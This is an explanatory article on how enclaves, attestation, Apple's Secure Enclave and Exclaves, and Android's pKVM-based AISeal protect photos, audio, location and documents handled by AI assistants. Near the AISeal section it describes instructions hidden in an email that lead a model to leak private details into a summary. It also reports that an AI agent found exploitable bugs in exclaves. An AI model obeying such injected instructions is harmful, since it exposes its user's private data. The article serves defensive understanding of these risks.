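# On-device processing and trusted execution environments for sensitive images, audio, location and documents given to AI

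## Where sensitive inputs can be processed and what an enclave is

On-device processing and trusted execution environments let an AI system work on personal data without giving a readable copy to the company that runs it. With on-device processing, the model runs on the user's own phone, computer or speaker, so the input need not travel to a server. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that hardware isolates, so that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, should be unable to read or change what runs there. One such isolated compartment is called an enclave. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, traces the idea to a 2006 mobile-phone standard. TEEs now have a new use because people share photographs, speech, locations and documents with AI assistants, and the most capable models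 are far too large to run on a phone.

### What the inputs reveal

A camera records whatever is in front of it, whether or not the photographer noticed. In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers reported that workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Kenya, had reviewed footage from Meta's camera glasses in which people undressed, used the bathroom or had financial details in view. *'Feeding the beast'* (Hong, 2026) describes the resulting lawsuit, which the plaintiffs widened in August to cover bystanders who had never bought or worn the glasses. Meta disputes the allegations, and no court has ruled on them. The company says that it may review data when people use its assistant, and that it tries to filter out identifying information. It also told Fortune (2026) that a white light flashes whenever the glasses capture a photo or video, but bystanders can't learn from the light where the footage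 is sent.

A voice recording can reveal more about a speaker than the words alone. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 audio models on some 22,000 clips of real speakers, asking about the speaker's age, health, income and other traits. Nine openly available models identified the speaker's gender correctly 93 percent of the time on average. For income, the best model was right 61 percent of the time, but the nine averaged 26 percent. When the models were given only a transcript, accuracy fell below random guessing, so their answers about the clips drew on the sound of the voice.

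Microphones also record bystanders. *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on recordings with a second person talking in the background, some of them in coffee shops and waiting rooms. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 65.5 percent of questions about what that person had said. When instructed to listen only to the main speaker, it declined 59.2 percent of such questions and answered the rest. The researchers then trained two small models to decline more than 93 percent. This training substantially reduces what the models reveal about bystanders, but the recording still goes to wherever the model runs.

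Location data is revealing mostly because of repeated patterns. A phone's location history shows where its owner sleeps, a weekly stop at a clinic can suggest a diagnosis, and anyone who travels with the owner leaves the same trail. Older defences mainly protect explicit data such as coordinates and trajectories, according to *Not Where You Think* (2026), but current models can also infer a place from what a picture shows. *VeilLens* (2026) studies this problem in street photographs from European cities, where the clues are faint and scattered across the frame, and counts any guess within 10 kilometres of the true location as a privacy failure. Deleting a photo's embedded coordinates therefore does not reliably hide where it was taken.

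Documents combine facts that people otherwise keep separate. A hospital letter may include a patient's name, date of birth and diagnosis on one page, along with the illnesses of relatives who never agreed to share them. *Cerium* (2025), a paper on encrypted computation, lists patient records among the data that may be too sensitive to share with an outside model provider.

### One photograph, sent to a cloud assistant

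Suppose someone photographs a letter, with a child at the edge of the frame, and asks an ordinary cloud assistant what the letter means. Engineers distinguish three states of data such as this photo: in transit over a network, at rest in storage, and in use while a processor works on it.

The app encrypts the photo before it leaves the phone, so the Wi-Fi owner and the network carriers handle only scrambled data. The service's server has the key and must decrypt the photo on arrival. *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model could not produce a useful answer from the scrambled version. The photo is readable in the server's memory while the model works. If the service keeps a copy afterwards, it will normally encrypt the copy on disk with a key that the service controls. This protects the photo if someone steals the disk,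 but does little to stop an employee whose tools can open the file.

The middle stage is the exposed one. Many services rent their servers as virtual machines from a cloud company, which uses a program called a hypervisor to run several of them on one computer. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) points out that a cloud provider with access to the hypervisor can read the user's data unencrypted, whatever protections the application has.

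One alternative is to compute on encrypted data. With fully homomorphic encryption, the server does its arithmetic on encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted answer that only the user's key can open. Processing times are falling fast but are still far longer than without encryption. Reading a prompt of 128 tokens (word fragments) with Llama 3 8B, a small model, took 366 seconds on one Nvidia H100 chip in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) and 94.5 seconds in *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026), compared with 0.03 seconds without encryption in *Cerium*'s measurements. Generating text is slower still, at 544 seconds per token for the tiny GPT-2 small in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026), which makes large models impractical for now.

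### Three other places to process it

The practical alternatives accept that the model must have readable data, and change where that happens.

The simplest place to process the photo is on the phone, under its ordinary operating system. The photo then need not go to the service, but the model will be less capable, since consumer devices can run only lightweight models, as de Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues note in *AI Assistants*. A sandbox, the set of limits that the operating system places on what each program can read, write or send, restricts other apps but not the operating system itself. The phrase "on-device" describes only where the model runs, so an app that explains the letter locally can still upload the photo as a backup.

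An enclave on a phone protects data from the phone's own operating system. It may be a separate processor, as with Apple's Secure Enclave, or an isolated mode of the main processor, as with Arm's TrustZone, which is common in mobile devices. It protects only what happens inside it. If the ordinary camera app took a picture, the operating system handled that picture before it reached the enclave.

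An enclave on a server can hold a large model. Intel's older design, SGX, protects only the sensitive part of a program, which developers must separate from the rest. This keeps the protected code small, but the separation is laborious and, according to ANSSI, SGX does not support graphics processors, the chips on which large models run. Newer designs, including AMD's SEV and Intel's TDX, protect an entire virtual machine, known as a confidential virtual machine, so existing software can run unchanged. Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to the graphics processor's memory, which holds the model and the user's data during the computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and close to zero for a 70-billion-parameter one. This small slowdown is the main reason companies use enclaves instead of homomorphic encryption.

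### What the hardware does

*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, defines a trusted execution environment (TEE) by three properties: outsiders cannot view the data in use inside it, cannot add, remove or alter that data, and cannot add, remove or alter the code. The definition requires "a level of assurance" of each property, which is weaker than a guarantee.

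The server designs rely heavily on encrypted memory. The processor fetches data from the memory chips and decrypts it with a key that no software can read, not even the hypervisor. It computes on the readable data within its own isolated circuits, then encrypts the result before writing it back. A host that copies the memory gets only encrypted data. Unlike homomorphic encryption, an enclave decrypts the data inside the processor, so security depends on the hardware's isolation as well as on mathematics.

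### How a phone checks a server before sending anything

These protections help a user only if their phone can verify that it is connected to an enclave and not an ordinary server. This check is called attestation. Details vary between products, but a typical exchange works as follows.

1. The service publishes the software *P* that its enclave will run. A hash function *H* turns it into a short fingerprint, the measurement *m* = *H*(*P*). Changing a single character of *P* changes *m*.
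2. The phone contacts the server and sends a random number, so that an old reply will not do.
3. The enclave creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one inside. The processor writes a report that contains *m*, the chip's model and firmware version, the random number and the enclave's public key. It signs the report with a key built into the chip.
4. The phone checks the signature. The chip's maker has vouched for the chip's key with a signature of its own, so the chain ends at the maker's public certificate. This is the root of trust: the chip or key whose honesty every later check depends on. The phone also compares *m* with the measurements it accepts, and confirms that the firmware is current and the random number is its own.
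5. If everything matches, the phone and the enclave use the public key to agree on a session key. The phone encrypts the photo with it and sends the photo. The cloud host relays data that it cannot open.
6. The enclave decrypts the photo, runs the model and returns the answer under the same session key.

If any check fails, the phone sends nothing. The RFC Editor's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an internet specification for such exchanges, gives the example of a healthcare system that sends patient records only to computers known to be in a good state. In its terms, the server is the attester and the phone is the relying party, and a separate verifier may do the checking.

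The signed report includes the enclave's public key so that a dishonest host can't substitute its own. A report without the key proves only that a genuine enclave exists somewhere. The host could obtain such a report from a real enclave, pass it on with its own key, and then read the photo.

The measurement identifies the software but doesn't show whether it behaves well. A program that copied every photo to an outside address would still have a valid measurement. Someone therefore has to read the code, and the phone has to accept only code that people have had the chance to read. To make this possible, some services keep a transparency log, a public list of software releases to which they can add entries but from which they cannot remove any without being noticed. The measurement also covers only what is in the enclave's memory at the start. Code that arrives later is not covered unless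 the first program checks it before running it, and each program after that must do the same for any code it loads.

ANSSI thinks users can never meaningfully attest a cloud provider's "confidential service", and should treat it with the same caution as the ordinary version. That seems right when the service's software is secret, but less so when the provider publishes the software and the phone rejects any measurement missing from the log. Even then, the user depends on strangers to have read the code carefully.

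The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. For an ordinary cloud assistant, it includes the host's operating system and hypervisor. An enclave removes those two from the base but leaves the chip, its firmware and everything loaded into the enclave, which for a confidential virtual machine includes a whole operating system. The phone app also stays in the base because it checks the enclave.

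### Who might want the photograph

Six kinds of adversary cover most of the published cases. Each processing location protects against only some of them, so whether it is enough depends on whom the user is worried about.

| Adversary | Phone, ordinary software | Enclave on the phone | Enclave on a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another app on the phone | Sandbox and permissions limit it | Cannot read inside the enclave | No help: the original is still on the phone |
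| A compromised phone operating system | No protection | Protects only what stays inside | No help |
| The service's staff | Receive nothing, unless the app also uploads | Same | Cannot read the data, if the attested software offers no way out |
| The cloud host | Plays no part | Plays no part | The adversary this design is for |
| Someone with physical access | Depends on the phone's lock and encryption | Harder, since isolated hardware guards the data | Partial protection |
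| A court order | Can reach the owner and the phone | Same | Can reach whatever the service stores, and perhaps its software |

The entries for the cloud host and for physical access overlap, because the host owns the building. The Confidential Computing Consortium says enclaves should withstand simple physical attacks, such as tapping the connection between processor and memory, and excludes only long or invasive work on the chip. ANSSI, writing three years later, reports that hardware vendors exclude physical attacks from their security targets altogether. It also concludes that the technology is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, partly because of side channels, which are indirect signs such as timing that can reveal what a processor is working on. It still recommends turning the protection on. The two positions are compatible if the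 Consortium's stated aim is read literally, as making snooping by the machine's operator no longer "economically or logically viable". An enclave makes casual or wholesale reading of users' photos much harder, but it gives less protection to someone whom a capable host has singled out.

Court orders work differently because they turn an honest company into the adversary. Knodel and colleagues recount reports from February 2025 that the British government had ordered Apple to give it access to users' encrypted backups. A service that never receives the photo, or whose enclave deletes it after answering, has no copy to surrender. An order could still require the service to run different software from then on. A transparency log would let anyone monitoring it see such a change, but would not prevent it. An order served on the chip's maker would target the root of trust itself, and ANSSI notes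 that enclave designs assume the manufacturer is uncompromised.

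## Face images, camera and microphone on Apple devices

Apple designs the chips and operating systems in its devices, so an iPhone owner depends on one company for the root of trust and most of the software above it. Two of Apple's hardware protections for face, camera and microphone data have similar names. The Secure Enclave is a separate processor that protects encryption keys and Face ID data. Secure Exclaves are isolated programs on the main processor that handle live camera and microphone data.

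### The Secure Enclave

Every iPhone since the 5s, every HomePod speaker and every Mac with Apple's own chips has a Secure Enclave. *Apple Platform Security* (Apple, 2026) describes it as a subsystem with its own processor, operating system (sepOS) and region of memory. No other software runs on that processor, which helps against side-channel attacks that depend on sharing a processor core with the target. Apple aims to keep the data inside secret even if an attacker takes over the kernel, the core of the main operating system.

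The Secure Enclave starts up separately from the rest of the device. It first runs code from its Boot ROM, which Apple writes during manufacturing and no update can change. The main processor supplies a copy of sepOS, the Secure Enclave's operating system. The Boot ROM code moves this copy into protected memory before checking its hash and signature, so the main processor cannot swap the software after the check. If the signature is invalid, the Secure Enclave cannot be used until the chip resets.

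Chips since the A13 also keep a running hash of the code that the Secure Enclave loads during startup. This hash is a measurement, like the one a server reports in attestation, but the phone also uses it to make keys. In outline, such a key is *K* = *f*(*u*, *m*), where *u* is a secret number unique to the device and *m* is the measurement. Altered software would change *m* and therefore *K*, and the new key would not decrypt data encrypted with the old one.

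The Secure Enclave generates a random number, *u*, in the factory and fuses it into the chip. Apple says neither it nor its suppliers can obtain the number. Even sepOS can use keys derived from *u* only through the encryption hardware, and cannot extract them. Face ID data is tied to *u*, so a copy would be unreadable on another phone.

The Secure Enclave's working data also needs protection, because it is stored in part of the device's ordinary memory chips. At each startup, the Secure Enclave creates a new random key and uses it to encrypt every block of data it writes. It also stores a tag with each block, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the block. If the tag doesn't match when the Secure Enclave reads the block back, it stops accepting requests until the device restarts. Someone could still pass this check by putting back an old block with its old, valid tag. To prevent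 this, each block has also had a number that must be current since the A11 chip, and the Secure Enclave can verify all these numbers against a value in its internal memory.

A companion storage chip limits guesses at the owner's passcode. It adds one to a counter before checking each guess, so an attacker who cuts the power during a check should not get an uncounted attempt. On an iPhone, the chip erases the data that the passcode protects if attempts exceed the limit of 10.

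### From the camera to a Face ID match

When someone raises their phone, its front camera system looks for a face and, by default, checks that the person's eyes are open and looking at the device. It then projects and reads thousands of infrared dots to build a depth map, and takes a flat infrared image. The camera randomises the order of these captures and projects a pattern specific to that device to make masks and replayed recordings less likely to work. It digitally signs the sequence and sends it to the Secure Enclave.

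The Secure Enclave uses a neural network to compare faces. In the A11 to A13 chips, it had its own hardware for this. Since the A14, it has shared the Neural Engine, the part of the main chip that speeds up AI models for ordinary apps. A hardware controller switches the engine between ordinary and Secure Enclave tasks, and resets its state each time so that no face data remains for the next app. During Secure Enclave tasks, the engine can reach only authorised regions of memory, which are encrypted with a separate key.

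The network converts the images into a mathematical representation of the face and compares it with the template, the representation created at enrolment. The template combines several poses, and the Secure Enclave encrypts it before storing it. Face ID also adapts to changes in the owner's appearance. The rest of the phone receives only the result of the comparison, which determines whether the lock screen opens. A banking app that requests Face ID receives confirmation of a match but no image.

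Apple devices handle fingerprints similarly. Apple says that the Secure Enclave briefly holds the raw scan in encrypted memory and then discards it. The analysis drops the fine detail needed to reconstruct the fingerprint, and the device does not send the template to Apple or include it in backups.

### What the Secure Enclave does not do

The Secure Enclave protects cryptographic keys and biometric templates, and the Neural Engine's secure mode processes images of faces and, on the Vision Pro headset, eyes. AI models that describe a holiday photo or summarise a hospital letter run outside both.

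The Secure Enclave helps protect photos stored on an iPhone. The phone encrypts its storage, and a dedicated circuit between the storage and the main memory decrypts each file as it is read. The Secure Enclave manages the keys so that the main processor handles them only in encrypted form. This protects a photo from someone who steals a locked phone or removes its storage chip, but the decrypted photo goes into ordinary memory, where the operating system and the app that opened it can read it.

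### Exclaves and their separate kernel

Some features need the camera or microphone to keep working in the background. A smart display that greets whoever walks in must examine camera frames continuously, and someone who took over its operating system could turn it into a surveillance device. *Modern iOS Security Features* (Steffin and Classen, 2025) explains that Apple's main kernel, XNU, has traditionally operated as a single privileged zone, so an attacker who compromises it gains control over nearly everything.

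Exclaves isolate selected components from XNU. An exclave is an enclave in the general sense, but unlike the Secure Enclave, it has no processor of its own. The Eclectic Light Company's *Do M4 chips have a new security processor?* (2025) reports, based on Apple's published source code, that exclaves run on the ordinary processor cores or on the Neural Engine. They can therefore use the full speed of the main processor, as MacRumors' *Apple Explains How HomeView Keeps Camera Data Private* (2026) notes.

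Exclaves run on a separate secure kernel, a customised version of L4, which is a very small kernel design that Apple also uses in the Secure Enclave. *常時マイク・カメラオンの時代に、Appleはいかにして「プライバシーの矛盾」を破綻させずに解決したのか？*, Mac OTAKARA's Japanese summary of Apple's own description, gives the fullest account of how this kernel works with XNU. The secure kernel has no scheduler, so XNU gives it processor time. A compromised XNU could presumably stop an exclave from running, but controlling its processor time gives XNU no access to the exclave's memory.

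Memory isolation depends on the Secure Page Table Monitor, which has more privilege than XNU. Only the monitor controls the tables that determine which software can access which parts of physical memory. It labels each page of memory by owner. XNU cannot relabel a page that belongs to an exclave or map it into its own memory, even if an attacker controls XNU.

An isolated program could still leak data through its messages, so Apple restricts those too. At startup, a setup program creates the channels listed in a fixed plan and then deletes itself. No program that starts later can open a new kind of channel. Messages can contain only predefined types of data, and Apple reviews each connection to the main system to limit what can pass. Users depend on that review, because a badly chosen message type would leak data without anyone breaking the isolation.

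Apple has also used formal verification, which means proving mathematically that code matches a specification, on the secure kernel. Mac OTAKARA lists errors that the proofs rule out, such as faults in how the kernel transfers access rights between programs. The proofs don't cover bugs in the programs that run on top of the kernel.

Outside researchers have confirmed much of this structure. Steffin and Classen reverse-engineered Apple's compiled software in 2025 and found that only the monitor controls memory labels, and that it separates exclaves from XNU. They concluded that the changes improve security, because taking over XNU no longer immediately gives an attacker the highest level of trust. RECON's *Beyond XNU* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, describes the same separate kernel. A 2025 analysis quoted in Tsai's *Apple Exclaves* found exclaves active only from the M4 and A18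 chips onwards, so on phones the protection starts with the iPhone 16.

### HomeView and "Hey Siri"

In October 2026 Apple announced HomeView, a smart display that can recognise up to six people (Miller, 2026, *Here's how HomeView's facial recognition works*). Apple explained the protections behind it on November 12. By "ambient sensing", Apple means using a camera and microphone to understand the surroundings and recognise an enrolled user's face and voice. Apple says such a feature "must never record audio or video" or expose it to the rest of the operating system (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Secure Exclaves and Ambient Sensing*). It also says that the main operating system, apps and Apple itself cannot access the data that exclaves process.

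*Apple details Secure Exclaves, isolated runtimes for camera and microphone data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes two modes. In ambient mode, raw sound and images stay inside the exclaves, which discard them after processing, and only specific results can leave. In active mode, such as during a video call, the full camera or microphone data can go to the main operating system, and an indicator must show when this happens.

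HomeView recognises people in ambient mode. According to Mac OTAKARA, this works as follows.

1. At startup, a person-recognition exclave loads the household's face and voice models and a database of identities from secure storage.
2. A camera exclave receives the video frames, finds any faces and crops them. It notifies the main operating system that someone may be present, but keeps the images.
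3. An audio exclave receives the microphone signal at the same time, removes echoes and passes the sound to the person-recognition exclave.
4. The Neural Engine runs the face and voice models through a queue reserved for exclaves, and clears its local storage before it returns to other work.
5. The exclaves compare the resulting face and voice prints with the database and calculate how confident the match is.
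6. The main operating system receives a person's identifier, their position and the confidence score.

MacTechNews' *Apple nennt Details zur HomeView-Personenerkennung über die "Secure Exclaves"* lists the same three results. Apple's promise about isolated data does not cover them, because the main operating system needs them to personalise the display. They reveal far less than video, but an attacker who controlled that system could use several weeks of results to learn who is usually home and when.

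The camera exclave has to find a face before the system can tell whether it belongs to an enrolled person, so the exclave also processes the faces of guests who never agreed to this. The design keeps their images inside the exclaves, but ambient mode has no indicator to tell guests that the camera is analysing the room.

The iPhone 18 Pro uses exclaves to detect "Hey Siri". A low-power processor listens all the time and wakes the main processor when it detects something like the phrase. The buffered sound passes through an audio exclave to a Siri exclave, which checks it with a more accurate model. If the model confirms the phrase, the main operating system receives a signal to start Siri, but none of the sound the exclaves have already received. Siri must then request the microphone, which moves the phone into active mode and requires the indicator to be on. According to MacTechNews, exclaves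 also support two Apple Watch features, Siri Recap and Live Rewind.

### When the indicator fails to show

Users can see this switch between modes only through the indicator, so the indicator's reliability matters as much as the isolation. Traditionally, the indicator was a light beside the camera. If Apple wired such a light to the sensor on a device that watches continuously, the light would always be on, and nobody could tell background recognition from recording. Software therefore has to decide when to turn the indicator on, and an attacker could try to interfere with that decision.

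Even separate camera lights have failed. According to heise online's *MacBook Neo*, researchers found a way more than ten years ago to switch off the camera light with software on MacBooks from up to about 2008. Apple protects some microphones more strongly, by disconnecting a MacBook's microphone in hardware when the lid is closed. iPhones appear to rely on software indicators alone.

In 2020 Apple added coloured dots to the iPhone's status bar, green for the camera and orange for the microphone. Ordinary apps cannot turn them off, but the main operating system drew them, so an attacker who controlled that system could hide them. Steffin and Classen hid the dot on an iPhone 8 that they had jailbroken, meaning they had removed its built-in restrictions. They judged the original indicator useful against apps that access the camera in the normal way, but easy to defeat on a compromised phone.

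Commercial spyware does the same. In *How Predator spyware defeats iOS recording indicators*, Avraham and Ke (2026), of the security company Jamf, analysed samples of Predator and found that a single interception suppressed both recording-indicator dots while the phone continued to work normally. The technique requires an attacker to have already fully compromised the phone, including its kernel, by other means. Avraham and Ke stress that they found no new flaw for Apple to patch.

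Few people will face this attack, but those who do are unlikely to notice it. In *Research*, a report for the news site The Record, Smalley links Predator to the surveillance of politicians and activists and says it can infect a phone without its owner touching anything. The US government restricted trade with Predator's parent company, Intellexa, in July 2023. According to heise online, the spyware could hide the indicators on iOS 18 at least, but nobody had established whether this also worked on the iPhone 16 and later models.

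Apple's newer design moves control of the indicator into an exclave. The MacBook Neo has a camera indicator on its screen, and TidBITS's *What's New in Apple's Platform Security Guide* reports that a section on this indicator was the only change to Apple's guide in March 2026. Pogorelec lists the MacBook Neo and HomeView among the devices that use exclaves to protect their camera indicators. On the iPhone 18 Pro, iPhone 18 Pro Max and iPhone Duo, exclaves protect both the camera and microphone indicators.

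According to Pogorelec, the central part is the Exclave Indicator Controller, which withholds full camera or microphone data from the main operating system until it has checked that the indicator is lit and has stayed in view long enough. On HomeView, the controller operates the light directly and makes sure it is bright enough to see. On an iPhone, another exclave checks the brightness of the pixels that form the indicator dot and confirms that nearby pixels do not obscure it.

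Predator's method would not be enough against this design, because hiding the indicator dot would also cut off the camera or microphone data. Spyware that controlled the main operating system could still copy the picture and sound during a real video call, when the owner expects the dot to be on.

There is less independent evidence for the new indicator than for the isolation. Steffin and Classen found in Apple's public source code that the function for starting a sensor is also meant to display any indicators, but Apple had removed the code that shows how. Their conclusion that the new indicator is much harder to tamper with rests partly on assumptions about the parts they could not see. They also wrote it a year before Apple released HomeView and the iPhone 18 Pro.

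A more recent result suggests the opposite. The security researcher Stefan Esser is due to present attacks on exclaves at the Black Hat conference, and *Exclave Exploitation and the Camera Indicator Lights* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the abstract. Esser's team began with one bug in an exclave service on older devices. An AI agent then found more bugs, until the team could run its own code in exclaves on the newest devices and move between exclaves. The team then targeted the indicator light.

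Esser has not yet presented the details, including what access an attacker needs at the start and whether the attack exposed raw camera or microphone data. The abstract still gives reason to doubt MacTechNews's conclusion that exclaves prevent manipulated software from turning a HomeView into a listening device. The team's first bug was in a service, and proofs about the kernel do not cover services. Exclaves make an attack considerably harder because an attacker who has taken over the main operating system must still find further bugs, although the agent's success suggests that AI is making such bugs easier to find.

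### Once an app has the picture or sound

Exclaves stop protecting camera and microphone data when active mode begins. The main operating system receives the full picture or sound and passes it to the app that asked for it, if the user has granted permission. The app can then save, analyse or upload the data. Withdrawing permission later stops new recordings but does not retrieve old ones.

Like the light on Meta's glasses, the indicator doesn't show where the data goes. It doesn't appear at all when someone attaches an existing photo, voice memo or scanned letter to a question for an AI assistant, because no sensor switches on.

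In the earlier example of a photographed letter with a child at the edge of the frame, an iPhone 18 Pro has to turn on its indicator before the camera app can receive the image. The phone encrypts the saved photo with keys protected by the Secure Enclave. When the owner opens the photo in an assistant app, the phone decrypts all of it, including the part showing the child, into ordinary memory. If the assistant's model is too large for the phone, the app sends the photo to a server, which might be part of Apple's Private Cloud Compute or belong to another company. The phone's Secure Enclave and exclaves cannot control who reads the photo there.

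## Android's protected virtual machine for personal data

Apple's exclaves protect pictures and sound while a phone records them. On 7 October 2026, Google announced Android's on-device AI seal (AISeal), which is designed to protect personal data already on the phone. AISeal keeps the data in a protected virtual machine, an enclave on the phone's main processor, where it should stay private even if an attacker takes over Android.

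### Why an assistant's index is a risk

An assistant that tells its owner when to leave for the airport may need an airline's email, a message from a relative and a calendar entry, and it needs an index of the owner's data to find them quickly. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes an index that links emails, messages, calendar events and activity across apps. Android normally gives each app its own sandbox, so someone who breaks into one app gets mostly that app's data. Someone who breaks into the index could get data from all of the apps, along with connections that no single app had recorded.

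Android already has a separate area, the Private Compute Core, for features such as Live Caption and Smart Reply. According to *Private Compute Core Architecture* (2022), components in this area can use Android's ordinary interfaces but can otherwise exchange messages only with programs on a fixed list. The operating system enforces that list, so an attacker who controls the operating system can bypass it. AISeal instead relies on a layer beneath the operating system.

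### How pKVM keeps Android out

AISeal trusts a small hypervisor called pKVM (protected kernel-based virtual machine) to keep the operating system out of its vault. On a rented server, by contrast, the cloud provider controls the hypervisor, so a confidential virtual machine must protect its data from the hypervisor. On the phone, ordinary Android runs as one virtual machine, known as the host, and the vault runs as another. The Android Open Source Project's *Android Virtualization Framework (AVF) overview* states that the vault's data should remain confidential even if the host or another virtual machine is compromised.

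According to the Android Open Source Project's *Security* documentation, pKVM records which virtual machine owns each page of physical memory. When a program under Android requests an address, the processor looks it up first in Android's table and then in a second table that only pKVM can change. The vault's pages are missing from the second table, so the lookup fails even if an attacker has rewritten Android's kernel. pKVM also wipes the vault's pages before Android can reuse them.

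Some components of a phone can read memory without going through the main processor, and pKVM has to block that access too. This requires support from the chip, without which, according to the documentation, "confidentiality can't be provided". An Android owner therefore depends on the chip maker and the phone manufacturer as well as Google.

The privileged part of pKVM has roughly 10,000 lines of code, compared with 20 million in the Linux kernel on which Android is built. A smaller program has fewer places for bugs and is easier to verify mathematically. Google is supporting academic work on this kind of verification.

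The outside laboratory Dekra has also tested pKVM and judged it resistant to skilled and well-funded attackers, including those with inside knowledge, according to Google's *Android’s pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software*. SecurityWeek reported that the certificate makes users' data more secure, including data that on-device AI processes. This applies only to data that an app puts in a protected virtual machine. The certificate covers the hypervisor, and a bug in the software inside the virtual machine could still leak data.

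Data in the vault's long-term storage is protected by encryption instead. *Android Virtualization Framework*, a Google presentation at the 2022 Linux Plumbers Conference, explains that each protected virtual machine has its own secret key, which Android cannot obtain. As on Apple's Secure Enclave, the key depends on a secret unique to the device and on a measurement of the software, here from the bootloader up to the application.

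Ang and Jiang say that personal data in the vault is "cryptographically isolated". The phrase fits stored data better than data in use, because pKVM's page tables keep working memory private, according to Android's documentation. Server enclaves encrypt both stored data and data in use.

### What was ready at launch

Google designed the vault to hold databases, AI models and agents (assistants that carry out tasks). These services share one virtual machine because running several would use more memory and battery. Google's public Android source code includes tests for AISeal, with a separate folder for the services, called "tenants".

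The database was the most complete part at launch. It encrypts and indexes personal data, and currently uses AppSearch, Android's existing search library, as its reference implementation. Phone manufacturers can substitute their own database. It addresses a gap that Forough and colleagues described earlier in 2026, that no deployed enclave system protected the long-term stores that agents search for context.

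Ang and Jiang wrote that AISeal was planned to run foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind assistants, inside the protected virtual machine through "future integrations" with AICore, Android's service for running AI models on the device. The agents they described combine private data with a local model, so an agent can't work entirely inside the virtual machine until this integration is available.

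### Following a request for the day's schedule

Ang and Jiang give the example of an assistant that summarises the owner's schedule. The table shows how the completed design would handle such a request. Ang and Jiang describe steps 3 to 5, while steps 1 and 2 follow from the fact that the owner's apps and screen belong to ordinary Android.

| Step | Data | Does it cross the boundary? |
|---|---|---|
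| 1. Apps supply data for the index in advance | Copies of calendar entries, emails and messages | Yes, into the vault |
| 2. The owner asks for a summary of the day | The question | Yes, into the vault |
| 3. The agent searches the database | The matching entries | No |
| 4. The model reads the entries and writes a summary | The entries and the summary | No, once the model runs in the vault |
| 5. The outbound control releases the answer | The finished summary | Yes, out to ordinary Android |

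Until models run in the vault, step 4 requires the vault to send the matching entries to the assistant's model, which runs under ordinary Android. An attacker who controlled Android could then read those entries, but not the rest of the database.

The rule that only the "final, intended answer" may leave the virtual machine is harder to enforce than the memory boundary. pKVM only has to check who owns a page of memory, while an outbound control has to determine whether a piece of text contains more than the owner asked for. For example, instructions hidden in an email might cause the model to add private details to its summary.

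Engineers can limit this risk by separating the model from the data it searches. *From Pixels To Agents*, a Samsung Research presentation (Ozkan and Jeong, 2026), compares two designs. Putting the model and the agent's memory in one confidential virtual machine makes the system simpler and faster, but malicious instructions that mislead the model can also reach the memory. Moving the memory to a second virtual machine isolates it from the model but slows communication between them. AISeal's shared vault is closer to the first design, so it depends on access controls inside the vault to keep its tenants separate.

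A test version of Android 17 lets users record data leaving the Private Compute Core, according to *New Android 17 QPR2 feature lets you peek inside your phone's secure sandbox* (Siddiqui and AssembleDebug, 2026). A similar record for AISeal would also benefit users, because they could check whether its outbound rule works in practice.

### What a compromised Android could still reach

AISeal protects the copies in the vault, but the email app still has the original emails in its own sandbox, where an attacker who controls Android can read them. The vault can keep the index from this attacker, including the links between apps and anything an assistant has inferred from them. The index is worth protecting, but this is less protection than the announcement might suggest when it describes personal data surviving "a full host OS compromise".

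The attacker can also read any answer that Android displays. A one-line summary that mentions an appointment at a cancer clinic reveals a lot about the user, even if the attacker can't see the rest of the calendar.

A more serious possibility is that the attacker queries the vault directly. Normally, only one Android system service can open a channel to a protected virtual machine, but the Android Open Source Project lists this among the protections that fail once the host is compromised. The vault's own access controls would then determine whether it answers. If it did, the attacker could learn much of the database by making enough queries, without breaking pKVM's isolation.

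Android also controls when the protected virtual machine gets processor time, much as Apple's main kernel does for exclaves. An attacker who compromised Android could stop the virtual machine from running, or see when it was busy and for how long. Forough and colleagues warn that such patterns can reveal sensitive activity even when the content stays hidden.

Google provides a small version of Android, called Microdroid, for protected virtual machines. Microdroid's documentation says that it encrypts the data it stores but cannot detect every case in which an attacker replaces a block with an older encrypted version. The attacker still couldn't read the block, but an assistant might use out-of-date information. Apple's Secure Enclave protects its working memory against this kind of substitution.

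### What it costs to run a model inside an enclave on a phone

Researchers ran small models in phone enclaves well before AISeal. Bayerl, Frassetto and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Model Guard*, built a system that recognised spoken keywords in real time on an Arm development board, without an internet connection. They assumed that an attacker controlled all the ordinary software, including the operating system, but could not attack the hardware.

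Their system temporarily reserves one processor core and a region of memory for the enclave, and uses Arm's TrustZone hardware to keep other software out. The enclave sends attestation reports to the user and to the company that owns the model. The company then sends the encrypted model, followed by the key. Sound travels from the microphone to the enclave through TrustZone's protected mode, so the operating system never handles the recording. The recording is therefore protected from the moment of capture, whereas the emails and calendar entries in AISeal have already passed through ordinary apps.

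Keyword recognition needs only a tiny model, and TrustZone is poorly suited to larger ones. Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025), in *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, note that one TrustZone operating system offers only 32 MB of memory. Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) supports whole confidential virtual machines, called realms, with much more memory. As with pKVM, the main system allocates memory to a realm but cannot read that memory. In CCA, the processor itself checks each memory request against a record of which part of the system the memory belongs to.

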